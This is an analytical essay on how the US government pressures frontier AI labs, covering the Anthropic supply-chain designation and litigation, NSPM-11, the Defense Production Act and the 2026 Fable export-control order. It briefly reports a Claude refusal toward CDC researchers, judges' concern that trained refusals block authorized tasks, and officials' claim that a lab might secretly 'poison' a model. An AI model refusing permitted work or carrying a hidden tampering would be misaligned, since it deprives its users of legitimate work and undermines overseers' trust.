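Political scientists have studied this kind of pressure mainly in industries that regulate themselves. Fritz Scharpf described negotiation in the "shadow of hierarchy", where parties agree partly because they expect the state to impose something worse if they don't. An industry might write its own safety code to prevent a law, or a firm might comply to avoid a penalty. When a threat works, the government never has to carry it out, so outsiders struggle to tell a company that gave in from one that agreed willingly.

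One inequality captures the basic choice. A company that cares only about money complies when

C < p × S + B

C is the cost of complying, p is the chance that refusal brings a sanction, and S is what the sanction would cost the company. B is what the company loses by refusing even without a sanction, such as the profit on a contract.

Suppose officials ask a lab to drop one of its limits on military use. (The numbers here are invented.) Dropping the limit would cost the lab $300 million in lost customers and extra engineering. Refusing would lose it a contract worth $50 million in profit, and it sees a 10% chance of a sanction that would cost $2 billion. The expected cost of refusing is $200 million plus $50 million, or $250 million, so the lab refuses. Then a cabinet member attacks the lab on television, and its lawyers raise their estimate of the risk to 20%. The expected cost of refusing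 rises to $450 million, and the lab complies. Complying becomes the less expensive choice once the estimated risk passes 12.5%, so a fairly small increase in the lawyers' estimate can change the lab's decision before any official has signed anything.

Officials can also increase what a lab stands to lose by refusing, by threatening its sales to other customers. They have good reason to do so when the government buys little from the lab, as is the case with the leading AI labs.

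The inequality omits several factors. A lab's reputation may suffer if the president attacks it, or improve among customers who admire its refusal. Engineers who joined because of the lab's rules may leave if it abandons them. Precedent matters to both sides, since a company that yields this year may face a larger demand next year, and a government that punishes one lab shows the others what may happen if they refuse. A court may cancel the sanction. The government also loses the product of any supplier it shuts out, so its threat is less believable when it has no replacement. The threat works only if the company believes that complying will spare it.

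### The Pentagon's demand and Anthropic's refusal

Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), from the US District Court for the Northern District of California, sets out the undisputed facts of the best-documented case. American defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's Claude since 2024. Anthropic's usage policy for Pentagon work already allowed foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations, but it always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which a weapon attacks people without a human making the decision. Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing these two restrictions and could not see how the Pentagon used the model. While the restrictions were in force, the Pentagon gave the company a top-secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting.

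In the autumn of 2025, Anthropic and the Pentagon discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's internal AI platform. The Pentagon told Anthropic to remove every restriction and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept the two on surveillance and autonomous killing. From December, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, exchanged emails and draft clauses with the Pentagon's Emil Michael. Amodei argued that lawmakers had not anticipated what AI makes possible when they wrote surveillance law, and that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous killing. He repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

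Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February 2026. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns "understandable", but gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept the Pentagon's terms. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk and cut it off from the Pentagon, the Pentagon's partners and every other agency. Or he might invoke the Defense Production Act to make the company supply Claude without the restrictions.

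Lin later remarked that the first threat treated Anthropic as a danger and the second treated it as essential to national security. The threats contradict each other, but they make some sense as bargaining. A supplier that turns down a customer normally expects to lose only the sale. Hegseth's threats removed that option, since Anthropic would have to either keep selling or lose far more than its Pentagon contract.

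Amodei announced on 26 February that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" agree. At 3:47 p.m. the next day, before the deadline, Trump ordered every federal agency in a Truth Social post to stop using Anthropic's technology. He allowed heavy users such as the Pentagon six months to phase it out, and threatened "major civil and criminal consequences" if Anthropic did not help with the phase-out. A little over an hour later, Hegseth announced the designation on X and said that no company doing business with the military could conduct "any commercial activity" with Anthropic.

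Michael then wrote a four-page risk memo dated 2 March, and Hegseth signed the formal designation on 3 March. On the morning of 4 March, Michael told Amodei in an email about their draft contract that "we are very close here". According to Mayer Brown's *Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation Takes Effect* (2026), the Pentagon had never before applied this label to an American company.

More than a hundred business customers contacted Anthropic with doubts. One partner switched to a competing model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration, which is unrelated to defence. Anthropic estimated that the full set of measures could cut its 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars", far more than the $200 million ceiling on its Pentagon contract. The pressure therefore came almost entirely from the cost of the sanction (S) rather than from the contract (B).

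Hegseth's post also went beyond his legal powers. According to *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”*, the Justice Department later told the court that contractors could still use Claude for work outside the Pentagon, and that the designation did not stop them from using it, under a general licence, to write software for the Pentagon's security systems. But a contractor reading the post that Friday evening had no such assurance, so the safest response was to stop using Claude.

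### Two laws and two courts

Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March because Hegseth had relied on two laws. The older one, section 3252 of Title 10, covers only the Pentagon. The Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 covers executive agencies generally, and challenges to it go straight to the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit.

| | The older Pentagon law | The 2018 law |
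|---|---|---|
| Court | Federal district court in California | D.C. Circuit |
| First ruling | 26 March: judge blocks the designation | 8 April: judges leave the designation in force |
| Main ruling | 27 August: designation unlawful | 25 September: designation lawful, by 2–1 |
| Must the supplier have a bad motive? | Yes | No |
| Early December 2026 | Lin's ruling stands | Designation stands; Anthropic has asked for a rehearing |

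Lin's March injunction also suspended Trump's order to the agencies and Hegseth's ban on contractors doing business with Anthropic, but it left the Pentagon free to stop using Claude and buy from someone else. In April the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the second designation but sped up the case. The court weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm" to one company against judges managing the Pentagon's AI supply during a war, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

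Contractors spent the next months with one designation blocked and the other in force. The law firm A&O Shearman warned them that they still had duties under the 2018 law. The Air Force confused them further by issuing an order in July and reversing it in August. Meanwhile, the NSA kept using Anthropic's Mythos model. Judge Lin noted press reports of this, as well as White House talks with Amodei about working together on the model. The judge found no evidence explaining why officials would seek to work with a company they considered an intolerable risk.

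In August, Lin ruled that the government had retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism, denied it a fair hearing and broken the older law, which concerns the risk that an "adversary" will sabotage a security system. Michael had warned in his memo that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude in the middle of an operation, but the company showed that it cannot reach a model once the Pentagon has installed it. The government then argued instead that Anthropic might secretly "poison" a future version. Lin also quoted the memo, which gave Anthropic's "increasingly hostile manner through the press" as one reason the risk had grown. But she rejected the company's claim that the president had exceeded his constitutional powers by ordering agencies to stop using Claude.

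The government's lawyers argued that Anthropic might tamper with a model whatever its contract allowed. In her ruling, Lin concluded from this that the company could not have saved itself on 27 February by accepting the Pentagon's terms. This matters for the bargaining model because, if she is right, Hegseth's deadline offered nothing in return for compliance. But her conclusion is hard to reconcile with Michael's emails, and Lin also thought it plausible that officials would have quietly made a deal after punishing the company in public. An early concession probably would have helped Anthropic, even though the government's legal argument implied otherwise.

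The D.C. Circuit reached the opposite result a month later. Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, had "no reason to doubt" Anthropic's good intentions but considered them irrelevant. For them, the question under the 2018 law was "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", as quoted in ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). In the majority's view, the Pentagon could reasonably fear that Claude would refuse a task the Pentagon considered authorized, because Anthropic trains restrictions into it. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, writing that "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" is not a supply-chain risk under that law, according to ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026).

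Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) explains that the majority relied on Claude's refusal to answer researchers at one agency and Anthropic's alleged objection to a possible military operation. Lin had interpreted similar incidents differently. The researchers were at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was using the ordinary commercial Claude, and Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem. Before the designation, Amodei had told the Pentagon that the company had no objection to the operation. The D.C. Circuit judges asked only whether the Pentagon's concern was reasonable, and they resolved ambiguities in the law in the government's favour because national security was at stake.

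This reasoning could apply to other labs. Every leading developer trains its models to refuse some requests, and under the majority's reading an honest safety feature can count towards an exclusion. The contract dispute was also part of the evidence, so a lab that had accepted the Pentagon's terms would be in a stronger position. Supply-chain powers are also becoming more popular with officials. *DeepSeek Order Raises Stakes For AI Supply Chain Diligence* (Howard and Lerman, 2026) describes the new federal restrictions on the Chinese company DeepSeek as the latest example.

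Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit on 13 October to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling exposes American companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands (Varona, 2026, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). Former CIA director Leon Panetta and other former security officials supported the request (Foretek, 2026, *Catholic Scholars, Ex-Nat'l Security Officials Back Anthropic*). The government urged the court on 18 November to deny it. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks a rehearing is likely because the full court has overturned rulings for the executive in three major cases since 2018, though three cases are a small sample. No decision had been reported by early December. For now, the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its own supply chain and its contractors' defence work, while civilian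 agencies may use it.

### Who should set limits on military use

Hegseth held that the president and his commanders decide how to fight, within the law, and that a supplier gets no veto. Anthropic's leaders, unlike the president, do not answer to voters. Another argument is that a commander under attack could hardly wait for a supplier's approval. Michael told the court that, at a meeting in December 2025, Anthropic's leaders had said the Pentagon would need to call the company in real time for an exception to a restriction. *'America First' Think Tank Backs Pentagon In Anthropic Fight* (Foretek, 2026) reports that a think tank aligned with Trump cited Anthropic's own statements about the dangers of frontier AI to argue against the company.

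Amodei wrote that the Pentagon, not private companies, makes military decisions, and that Anthropic had never objected to a particular operation. He argued only that the maker of a model knows best where the model fails, and that the law has not caught up with what AI can do. Suppose an agency may lawfully hold location records on millions of people. Those people once had some protection because nobody had time to read all the records. A model can read them all and write a profile of each person, without any change in the law.

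"Lawful" is also less neutral than it looks, because the government's own lawyers interpret it first, often in secret. In *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right*, former NSA official Vinh Nguyen argues that nobody has settled whether the lab, the executive, the courts or Congress should set the limits. He wants Congress to write the ban on unlawful domestic surveillance into legislation. Michael Horowitz, a former Pentagon official writing separately in the same piece, supports keeping responsibility within the military chain of command but asks what the country gains by losing the talent and technology of a leading AI company.

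The two positions conflict less than their holders suggest. A government can decide what its forces do while a company declines to sell for certain purposes, provided the government can buy elsewhere. Hegseth told Anthropic that he had many other vendors, but in February the Pentagon's classified work still depended on Claude. That dependence was a good reason to find other suppliers, but it does not explain why a defence contractor must stop using Claude in its civilian business.

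Company restrictions are also weak protection for the public. Anthropic could not see whether the Pentagon obeyed its restrictions, and they would not bind the next supplier. A statute would apply to every model and would stay in force after a change of chief executive.

### How OpenAI and Google responded

OpenAI announced a Pentagon deal within hours of Anthropic's exclusion. In July it published principles under which its contracts do not allow its technology to be used for mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons or high-stakes automated decisions, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The first two limits are close to the restrictions Anthropic had refused to drop.

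The difference between OpenAI's limits and Anthropic's seems to be who interprets them. The contract language OpenAI published in February allowed its AI to be used for all lawful purposes, but not to direct autonomous weapons independently where law, regulation or Pentagon policy required human control. The Pentagon can rewrite its own policy, and in June Trump ordered it to update its main directive on autonomous weapons within 90 days. In an internal message that later leaked, Amodei called the safeguards in OpenAI's deal "safety theater", though he was not a neutral judge, since his company had just lost its place to a competitor. OpenAI says companies should help inform decisions about military AI but not make them alone, and it supports legislation on the riskiest uses. This approach got it a contract with some written limits, though the Pentagon has more room to interpret them than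 it had with Anthropic's.

Google had less to give up than Anthropic. In 2018, after its employees protested, it decided not to renew its work on Maven and promised not to build AI for weapons or for surveillance that violates international norms. It withdrew those promises in February 2025, months before its Pentagon contract and about a year before Hegseth's ultimatum to Anthropic. When the Pentagon later wanted "any lawful use" in every contract, Google could agree without publicly reversing itself. In the inequality, C was low for Google and very high for Anthropic, which told the court that dropping its limits would undermine the purpose its founders created it for.

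Neither company's agreement proves that the threat worked, because both may have wanted the business on those terms anyway. OpenAI made its deal before anyone knew how the courts would treat the designation. After February, every lab's estimate of p, the chance of a sanction, changed. Trade associations of government contractors told Lin that their members now feared similar treatment without any findings or hearing.

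### NSPM-11, sections 2(c) and 3(b)

On 5 June, three months after the designation, Trump turned part of the dispute into standing policy. In section 2(c) of the memorandum, the White House told the security agencies to add contract terms that ban vendors from disabling or changing AI systems without approval. The wording also covers any ability to "prevent use of" a system. Section 3(b) orders an end to contracts with companies that repeatedly show a "pattern of conduct" inconsistent with section 2.

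Crowell & Moring notes in an analysis on Mondaq that agencies can end a contract in two ways. Termination for convenience requires no fault, and the government normally pays for work already done. Termination for default, which treats the supplier as having broken the contract, is the harsher threat because it can leave the supplier owing money and damage its chances of winning other work.

Anthropic could meet the technical part of section 2(c) for any copy of Claude that the Pentagon installs on its own network, because the company cannot access that copy. Compliance is harder for a model that runs on a lab's own servers, so the lab's simplest option may be to give the Pentagon a copy. A rule meant to protect soldiers from a sudden shutdown would then give the government custody of more model weights.

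It is less clear whether a written limit on use also "prevents use". Crowell & Moring reads the memorandum as ordering agencies to end contracts with companies that want to limit how the government uses their products. The phrase "pattern of conduct" is vague too. Refusing the same clause in three contracts might count, or perhaps disabling a system twice. This vagueness can help officials, since a lab that doesn't know what counts may concede more than it has to.

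Nguyen sees the memorandum as a way for the government to create leverage over the labs. It can reward them with contracts and security help, penalize them by terminating contracts, and bring in several competitors so that no supplier becomes indispensable. In the inequality, section 3(b) makes the loss of B far more likely but adds little to S. A lab with large commercial revenue can withstand that loss. Termination is also easier to defend in court than Hegseth's ban on dealings with contractors, because even Lin accepted that the Pentagon may choose its own AI supplier.

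### The law on informal coercion

American courts dealt with this kind of pressure long before AI. In the 1950s, Rhode Island set up a commission to protect young people from obscene books. It could not ban anything, so it sent distributors lists of titles it found objectionable, thanked them in advance for their cooperation and reminded them that it could recommend prosecution. A police officer then visited to ask what they had done about the listed books. One distributor stopped selling them, and four publishers sued. In *Bantam Books v. Sullivan* (1963), the Supreme Court rejected the state's defence that the commission only gave advice, and ruled that it was running an unconstitutional system of informal censorship.

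The court applied the same principle in *National Rifle Association v. Vullo* (2024). The NRA alleged that Maria Vullo, who ran New York's financial regulator, had offered the insurer Lloyd's leniency over unrelated violations if it stopped doing business with gun groups. The justices ruled unanimously that this, if true, would violate the First Amendment. Officials may criticize a group and try to persuade others to avoid it, but they may not use their power to make others punish it for its speech. To tell persuasion from coercion, judges look at the official's tone, the official's power over the listener, whether the listener took the message as a threat, and whether the official mentioned consequences.

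Hegseth's post closely fits this pattern because he used his power over thousands of contractors to isolate a company he had just attacked for its views. Judge Lin cited *Vullo* when she rejected the government's argument that contract talks involve no protected speech.

A government supplier's speech still has less protection than a bookseller's. Courts give the government more freedom when it acts as an employer or customer, and they weigh a contractor's right to speak against the government's interest in getting its work done. Judge Lin found that this balancing test did not apply, because telling other companies to shun Anthropic goes well beyond choosing a supplier, and that Anthropic would win even if it did. Anthropic would have had a much weaker case if the Pentagon had just let the contract lapse.

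The First Amendment also protects a company that publicly criticizes the government better than one that only refuses its terms. Lin's retaliation ruling depended on Amodei's essays, interviews and public statement. A lab that declined the same clause in a private email and never criticized anyone might have no free-speech claim, though it could still argue that officials had exceeded a statute or denied it a hearing. Even an outspoken company could lose, since the D.C. Circuit rejected both the free-speech and the fair-hearing claims against the second designation.

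Improper pressure can also be hard to prove. Anthropic could show the judge a deadline, two posts and a memo complaining about the press, but most officials are more careful about leaving such evidence. At the hearing, the government's lawyer would not say whether ending a contract solely to stop criticism of the president would be unconstitutional. Officials may also not have to pay damages. When Vullo's case returned to the lower courts, an appeals court ruled in 2025 that she was immune from damages because the law had not been clear enough at the time.

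These cases give almost no protection to a company that gives in, since it has little reason to sue a government it has decided to please. They also don't cover polite requests. The White House made no public threat when it asked OpenAI in June 2026 to limit its next model to approved users. A court would probably call that persuasion rather than coercion, even though people at OpenAI knew what had happened to Anthropic.

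## The legal powers that can turn influence into control

A company can refuse a government request and accept the consequences, but once an official issues a binding order, it has to obey, go to court or break the law. No American statute gives the president a general power to take over an AI developer. A president would have to use laws that Congress wrote for steel, radio, patents and arms exports, and most of these cover only one part of an AI project.

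### What each power can compel

| Power | Who acts | Finding needed | What it can compel | Groundwork that helps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Production Act: priorities | President, through the Pentagon, Commerce and others | National defence needs it | Government orders go first; suppliers redirect scarce goods | Existing contracts |
| Defense Production Act: surveys | President, usually through Commerce | The act's purposes require the information | Answers, records and testimony | Earlier reports that show what to ask |
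| Defense Production Act: voluntary agreements | President or a delegate, with the attorney general | A direct threat to national defence or preparedness | Nothing, but members get antitrust protection | Labs used to meeting officials together |
| Export controls | Commerce | For example, a risk that foreign military intelligence will get the item | A licence before any export | Model tests and intelligence on foreign users |
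| Emergency economic powers | President, often through the Treasury | A declared emergency over an unusual threat from abroad | An end to dealings in which foreigners have an interest | Knowledge of investors and customers |
| Secrecy orders | Patent office, at a defence agency's request | Publication would harm national security | Silence about an invention in a patent application | Staff who can spot a sensitive method |
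| Wartime communications powers | President | War or a threat of war, for wire networks | Closure or government use of facilities, with compensation | Network maps and rehearsals |
| Equity stakes | An agency with money to invest | Depends on the law that supplies the money | Only what the owners agree to | Subsidies, or a lab's need for power and chips |
| New legislation | Congress | None, within constitutional limits | Almost anything, with compensation for property | Tested procedures that lawmakers can copy |

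The Defense Production Act has the widest reach on paper. Under title I, the president can make companies accept government orders and fill them before anyone else's when this is "necessary or appropriate to promote the national defense", as the Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026) explains. The president must meet a stricter test to control how a material reaches civilian buyers. To ration chips, for example, the president would have to find that they were scarce and essential to defence, and that the government could not get enough of them without seriously disrupting the market. Title III authorizes loans, purchases and subsidies. Title VII authorizes voluntary agreements and includes the survey power on which Biden based his reporting rules.

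The act no longer lets the government take property. The 1950 version did, but Congress let that power expire in 1953, according to the budget watchdog Taxpayers for Common Sense. A president can therefore use the act to make a lab fill government orders before those of other customers, but not to seize the lab.

Most of the act is also temporary and was due to expire on 30 September 2026. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Division B—Authorizing Extensions* (2026), a draft of part of a stopgap funding law, moved the date to 11 December. GovCon Wire's *New CR Blocks New Defense Production Starts* reported that the law took effect in early September. Reuters' *Trump invokes Cold War-era Defense Production Act for oil production, refining* reported that Trump used the act's financing powers for the oil industry on 22 October, after the old deadline. As of early December, most of the act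 appears to be in force but will lapse within days unless Congress renews it.

While the Defense Production Act is lapsed, agencies cannot award new contracts with a priority rating. The law firm Haynes Boone thinks they could arguably still place rated orders under contracts that already have a rating. If so, the government could more easily place rated orders with a lab that had already signed such a contract. A few sections of the act never expire, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2025). They include the provisions for voluntary agreements and a rule that protects companies from damages claims for complying with orders under the act.

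A House committee voted 41–0 in April for a bill that would renew the act until 2031. The bill would allow priority orders only during a declared national emergency, natural disaster or public health emergency. This limit would restrain presidents less than it seems to, because they often declare national emergencies and keep them in force for years.

Secrecy orders and the communications powers fit AI badly. The Invention Secrecy Act of 1951 covers inventions in patent applications, but labs protect their best training methods mainly by keeping them secret. The communications powers come from section 706 of the Communications Act of 1934, a successor to the radio law that the Navy used in 1917. A data centre that runs a model for users over the internet might count as part of a communications facility, but training a model there is much harder to describe as communication.

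### The export control directive of June 2026

Anthropic released two versions of the same model on Tuesday, 9 June 2026. Fable 5, the public version, had strong safeguards against hacking. Mythos 5 had fewer, and Anthropic offered it only to selected partners in Project Glasswing, its programme for cyber defenders. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) reports, citing a source close to the company, that Anthropic had notified the government several times about the launch and that nobody had objected.

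On Thursday evening, Amazon called administration officials about a report by its researchers, who had found a way around some of Fable's safeguards. Amazon is a major investor in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power. At least five other companies contacted officials that evening or the next morning. Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, then called a meeting of senior White House officials, according to The Decoder.

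Officials spent hours on Friday trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model, but the company refused. An Anthropic source told Axios that the government phoned at 1 p.m. and gave the company 90 minutes to take both versions down, without describing the threat, but The Decoder reports that the deadline came after the formal letter.

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick signed that letter, which reached Anthropic at 5:21 p.m. It was an "is informed" letter, which the Commerce Department uses to tell one company, privately and with immediate effect, that it needs a licence for a particular export. Officials had used such letters fairly regularly to control sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular buyers in China, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*. Lutnick's letter covered everyone in the world, including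 Anthropic's own employees, who was neither an American citizen nor a permanent resident. The Miami Herald reported that he threatened "prompt criminal and civil penalties" for disobedience. *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, by the law firm Greenberg Traurig, describes this as the first known American use of export controls on a specific frontier model for national security reasons.

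Anthropic disabled both versions for everybody, including Americans, whom Lutnick had not told it to cut off. The order applied at once, and the company could not reliably check its users' nationality in real time. Users lost access by about 10 p.m. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic argued that applying the same standard to every lab would essentially halt new frontier releases. It accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but wanted a statute with a fair and transparent process.

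The danger is still in dispute. David Sacks said the bypass made Fable usable as a cyber weapon and accused Amodei of refusing to fix it. An anonymous source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that the order would never have happened if Anthropic had taken the report seriously. Katie Moussouris, a security executive who reviewed the report at Anthropic's request, thought the government had badly overreacted. Anthropic later found that weaker public models, including some from competitors, could produce the same results. Anthropic ran those tests itself, but anyone with access to the models could check them, whereas the government published no evidence.

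Lutnick relaxed the order after two weeks. On 26 June he exempted "certain trusted partners" and Anthropic's foreign employees from the licence requirement for Mythos 5, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). The first organisations to get the model back operate or defend critical infrastructure in the United States. Fable stayed offline until he lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, and customers could use it again the next day.

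By then, Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time, but it also blocks harmless coding requests more often. *White House lifts export control on Anthropic* (Gold, 2026) quotes a post by Lutnick saying that his department had worked with the company to "analyze and approve" Fable. The word "approve" was striking because, four weeks earlier, Trump had signed an order whose testing section ruled out a licensing scheme.

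As the dispute ended, Lutnick wrote that Anthropic had agreed to work with the government on the release of future models and to report malicious activity, according to Mint's *‘We'll begin restoring access tomorrow’*. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) adds that the company would give officials expanded early access to major models and their safeguards, engineers to work alongside government testers, computing power for government research, and advance copies of its threat reports. Some of this continued work that had begun nearly two years earlier. Even so, a binding order that lasted 18 days was followed by voluntary commitments with no end date. The legal order produced more informal influence, which reverses the sequence in most forecasts, where informal influence leads to legal control.

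### Whether using a model is an export

Lutnick cited two legal grounds. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 allows interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. A Commerce regulation requires licences where there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia. Mayer Brown's lawyers saw some factual basis for this risk, given the model's hacking capabilities, but knew of no precedent for restricting every foreigner in every country on that basis.

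It is also unclear what Anthropic had exported. Under the regulations, releasing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States counts as exporting it to that person's home country. The law professor Rozenshtein (2026) argues in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* that this rule fits model weights well, because the weights are the technology. But someone who types a question into Fable never receives the weights. In 2009, 2011 and 2014, the Commerce Department advised companies that remote use of cloud software was not an export. In January 2026, the House passed a bill to extend the rules to remote access, which suggests that its members thought the rules did not yet cover it.

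Commerce could reply that access still leaks the technology, because a rival can train its own model on Fable's answers. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* compares this with compiled software, the form of a program that a computer runs. Engineers can sometimes reconstruct the source code from compiled software, with difficulty, but the rules do not treat giving compiled software to a foreigner in the United States as an export. The essay concludes that the directive's legal basis is novel and uncertain.

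Rozenshtein suggests a better argument for the government. The regulations define technology as information necessary to develop or use a controlled item, and an answer that helped someone build a hacking tool might qualify. That would support controls on some answers. To justify banning the whole model, officials would have to show that Anthropic's filters could not block those answers, a point the two sides disputed.

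No court ruled on these questions. Legion LegalTech, an American customer with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June but dropped the case once access returned, according to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*. Officials can therefore threaten to use the power again with no court ruling against it.

The restriction on employees has the firmest legal basis, at least for those who handle the weights, and it may also give officials the most leverage. Labs employ many foreign researchers. If those researchers cannot work with the weights, the lab will struggle to train its next model or even to fix the fault that worried the government. Officials can cause this disruption without taking any of the lab's shares or buildings.

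### What the security agencies did

Commerce signed the letter, but the reporter Amrith Ramkumar told PBS that national security and cybersecurity experts in the government were involved in the decision. Semafor's *White House’s export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* connects the order to fears that China would get hold of the model. An administration official told Axios that any model at the level of Mythos would have to go through the administration so that the national security apparatus could harden itself first. The Cairo Review infers from the episode that the NSA was probably involved.

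The NSA probably did not write the order, since the order reduced its own access to Mythos. Defense One's *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access after White House imposes limits* (2026) reported that some NSA analysts learned in June that they would lose Mythos 5. A US official told The Economist's defence editor that the agency's red teams had been using Mythos under authority that came through Project Glasswing, Anthropic's own programme. The teams might still have been able to use earlier versions under other arrangements.

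Security officials probably supplied the reasons for the order but did not control its terms. If the NSA had designed the order, it would presumably have kept its own access. The simpler explanation is that several offices acted in a hurry and nobody checked who was using the model, though NSA leaders may have asked for restrictions and someone in Commerce forgot to exempt the agency.

The Pentagon also reviews applications for export licences, along with the State and Energy departments, so if Anthropic had applied for one, military officials could have commented on it and objected.

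The episode also gave the NSA a reason to want its own copy of the weights, not just access through a company's programme. With a copy on a government machine, an analyst could have kept working during the dispute.

### A developer that refuses early access

Suppose a lab called Alder finishes a powerful model and refuses to let the NSA test it before its launch in six weeks. Alder has no government contracts to lose. The president wants the test done before the launch and asks the White House lawyers to try every available legal power.

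Officials start with a compulsory survey under the Defense Production Act, in which the Commerce Department asks Alder about its training runs, its test results and who holds the weights. An executive who wilfully refuses to answer risks a fine of up to $10,000 and a year in prison. Officials learn a good deal about the project from Alder's answers, but the NSA still cannot run the model.

Next, the Pentagon orders a month of early access and gives the order a priority rating. Under Commerce's rules, a supplier may reject a rated order for something it does not supply, or from a customer who won't accept its usual terms of sale. Alder replies that it doesn't sell unreleased models. Hegseth's threat to use the act against Anthropic never became an order, so there is no ruling on the limits of this argument. Once the model is on sale, Alder can no longer use it. Priority orders are therefore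 much more useful for guaranteeing the Pentagon a supply of a finished model than for getting it early access.

A voluntary agreement cannot bind Alder, but it could isolate the company. Its competitors could be protected from antitrust law while they agree on a common test with the government, and customers might then ask why Alder had not joined.

The Commerce Department now sends Alder an "is informed" letter, which tells it that it needs an export licence. The letter gives the NSA no right to the model, but officials can require tests as a condition of the licence. If Alder has built a way to verify nationality, which Anthropic lacked, it can still launch for Americans. Either way, its foreign researchers lose access to the weights, and the next model starts to fall behind schedule. Most labs would probably make a deal at this point.

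Alder still refuses, so the lawyers turn to the International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977. The president declares an emergency and bars foreigners from investing in Alder or buying from it. The Harvard Law Review essay argues that this power has a weaker legal basis than export controls because the act exempts "informational materials", a term that might cover a model's answers. The act also requires a threat that comes mostly from abroad, and Alder's refusal is domestic.

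The remaining powers achieve little. The government can't impose secrecy on a patent application for Alder's training method because Alder hasn't filed one. It can't use its power over wire networks because nobody has proclaimed a threat of war. The president offers to buy shares, and the founders decline. Congress passes a law requiring future models to be tested before release, but by then Alder's model has been on sale for months.

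The government could learn about Alder, delay it and cut off part of its market, but no existing power lets an official tell Alder's researchers what to train.

*Can You Nationalize a Frontier AI Lab?*, by jhallard, a former employee of a frontier lab, covers a similar refusal but reaches a gloomier conclusion. jhallard assumes that a determined government will always find a legal way, and considers what would be left of the lab afterwards. In the scenario, the Pentagon gets an existing model, which falls behind the frontier within a quarter. The Pentagon then forces the lab to remove the model's refusals. Senior researchers quit, investors lose confidence, and the government has to rescue a company that no longer leads. The first resignations are easy to believe, but the rest depends on a long chain of guesses. jhallard also sets the law aside too quickly. A model loses value every month,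 so a lab that ties up an order in court for a year may defeat the order's purpose even if it eventually loses the case.

### Compensation, the steel mills and judicial review

Under the Fifth Amendment, the government must pay just compensation, normally market value, when it takes private property for public use. It can take the property first and pay later, so the rule makes a takeover expensive without preventing it. Investors who have put tens of billions of dollars into a lab would expect a court to award them a very large sum.

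The government can restrict a business much more cheaply than it can take one. After federal officials seized the Pewee coal mine in 1943 to avert a strike, the Supreme Court ruled that the government had to cover losses from running it. Officials also ordered gold mines to close during the war, to free miners and equipment for more useful metals. In 1958 the court refused to compensate the owners of those mines because the government had never taken possession. An order that tells a lab not to release a model resembles the gold mine order. A president with a limited budget would therefore have good reason to prefer partial legal control.

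Voluntary sharing can weaken a lab's claim to compensation. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), the Supreme Court accepted that trade secrets are property. But it ruled that a company that gives data to an agency, knowing how the agency may use it, usually has no takings claim over that use. If a lab handed over its weights for 30 days of testing, its claim might depend on whether the agreement promised their return.

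The best-known limit on seizures dates from the Korean War. In April 1952, with a steel strike about to begin, President Truman ordered his commerce secretary, Charles Sawyer, to seize most of the country's steel mills. Most of the government's factory seizures after mid-1943 had been backed by a statute, but Truman had none and relied on his constitutional powers as president and commander in chief. In 1947, Congress had considered letting presidents seize plants in labour disputes and decided against it. On 2 June, the Supreme Court ruled 6–3 in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer* that Truman's seizure was unlawful.

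Later courts have relied most on Justice Robert Jackson's separate opinion. Jackson wrote that a president's power is greatest with Congress's approval, uncertain when Congress has been silent, and weakest against Congress's will. If a president seized an AI lab without a statute, the legal dispute would probably be over what Congress's silence means. Congress has never forbidden such a seizure, but it let the Defense Production Act's power to take property expire the year after Truman lost. The president would have a much better chance in court with a narrow order under an existing law, even if the order stretched that law a little.

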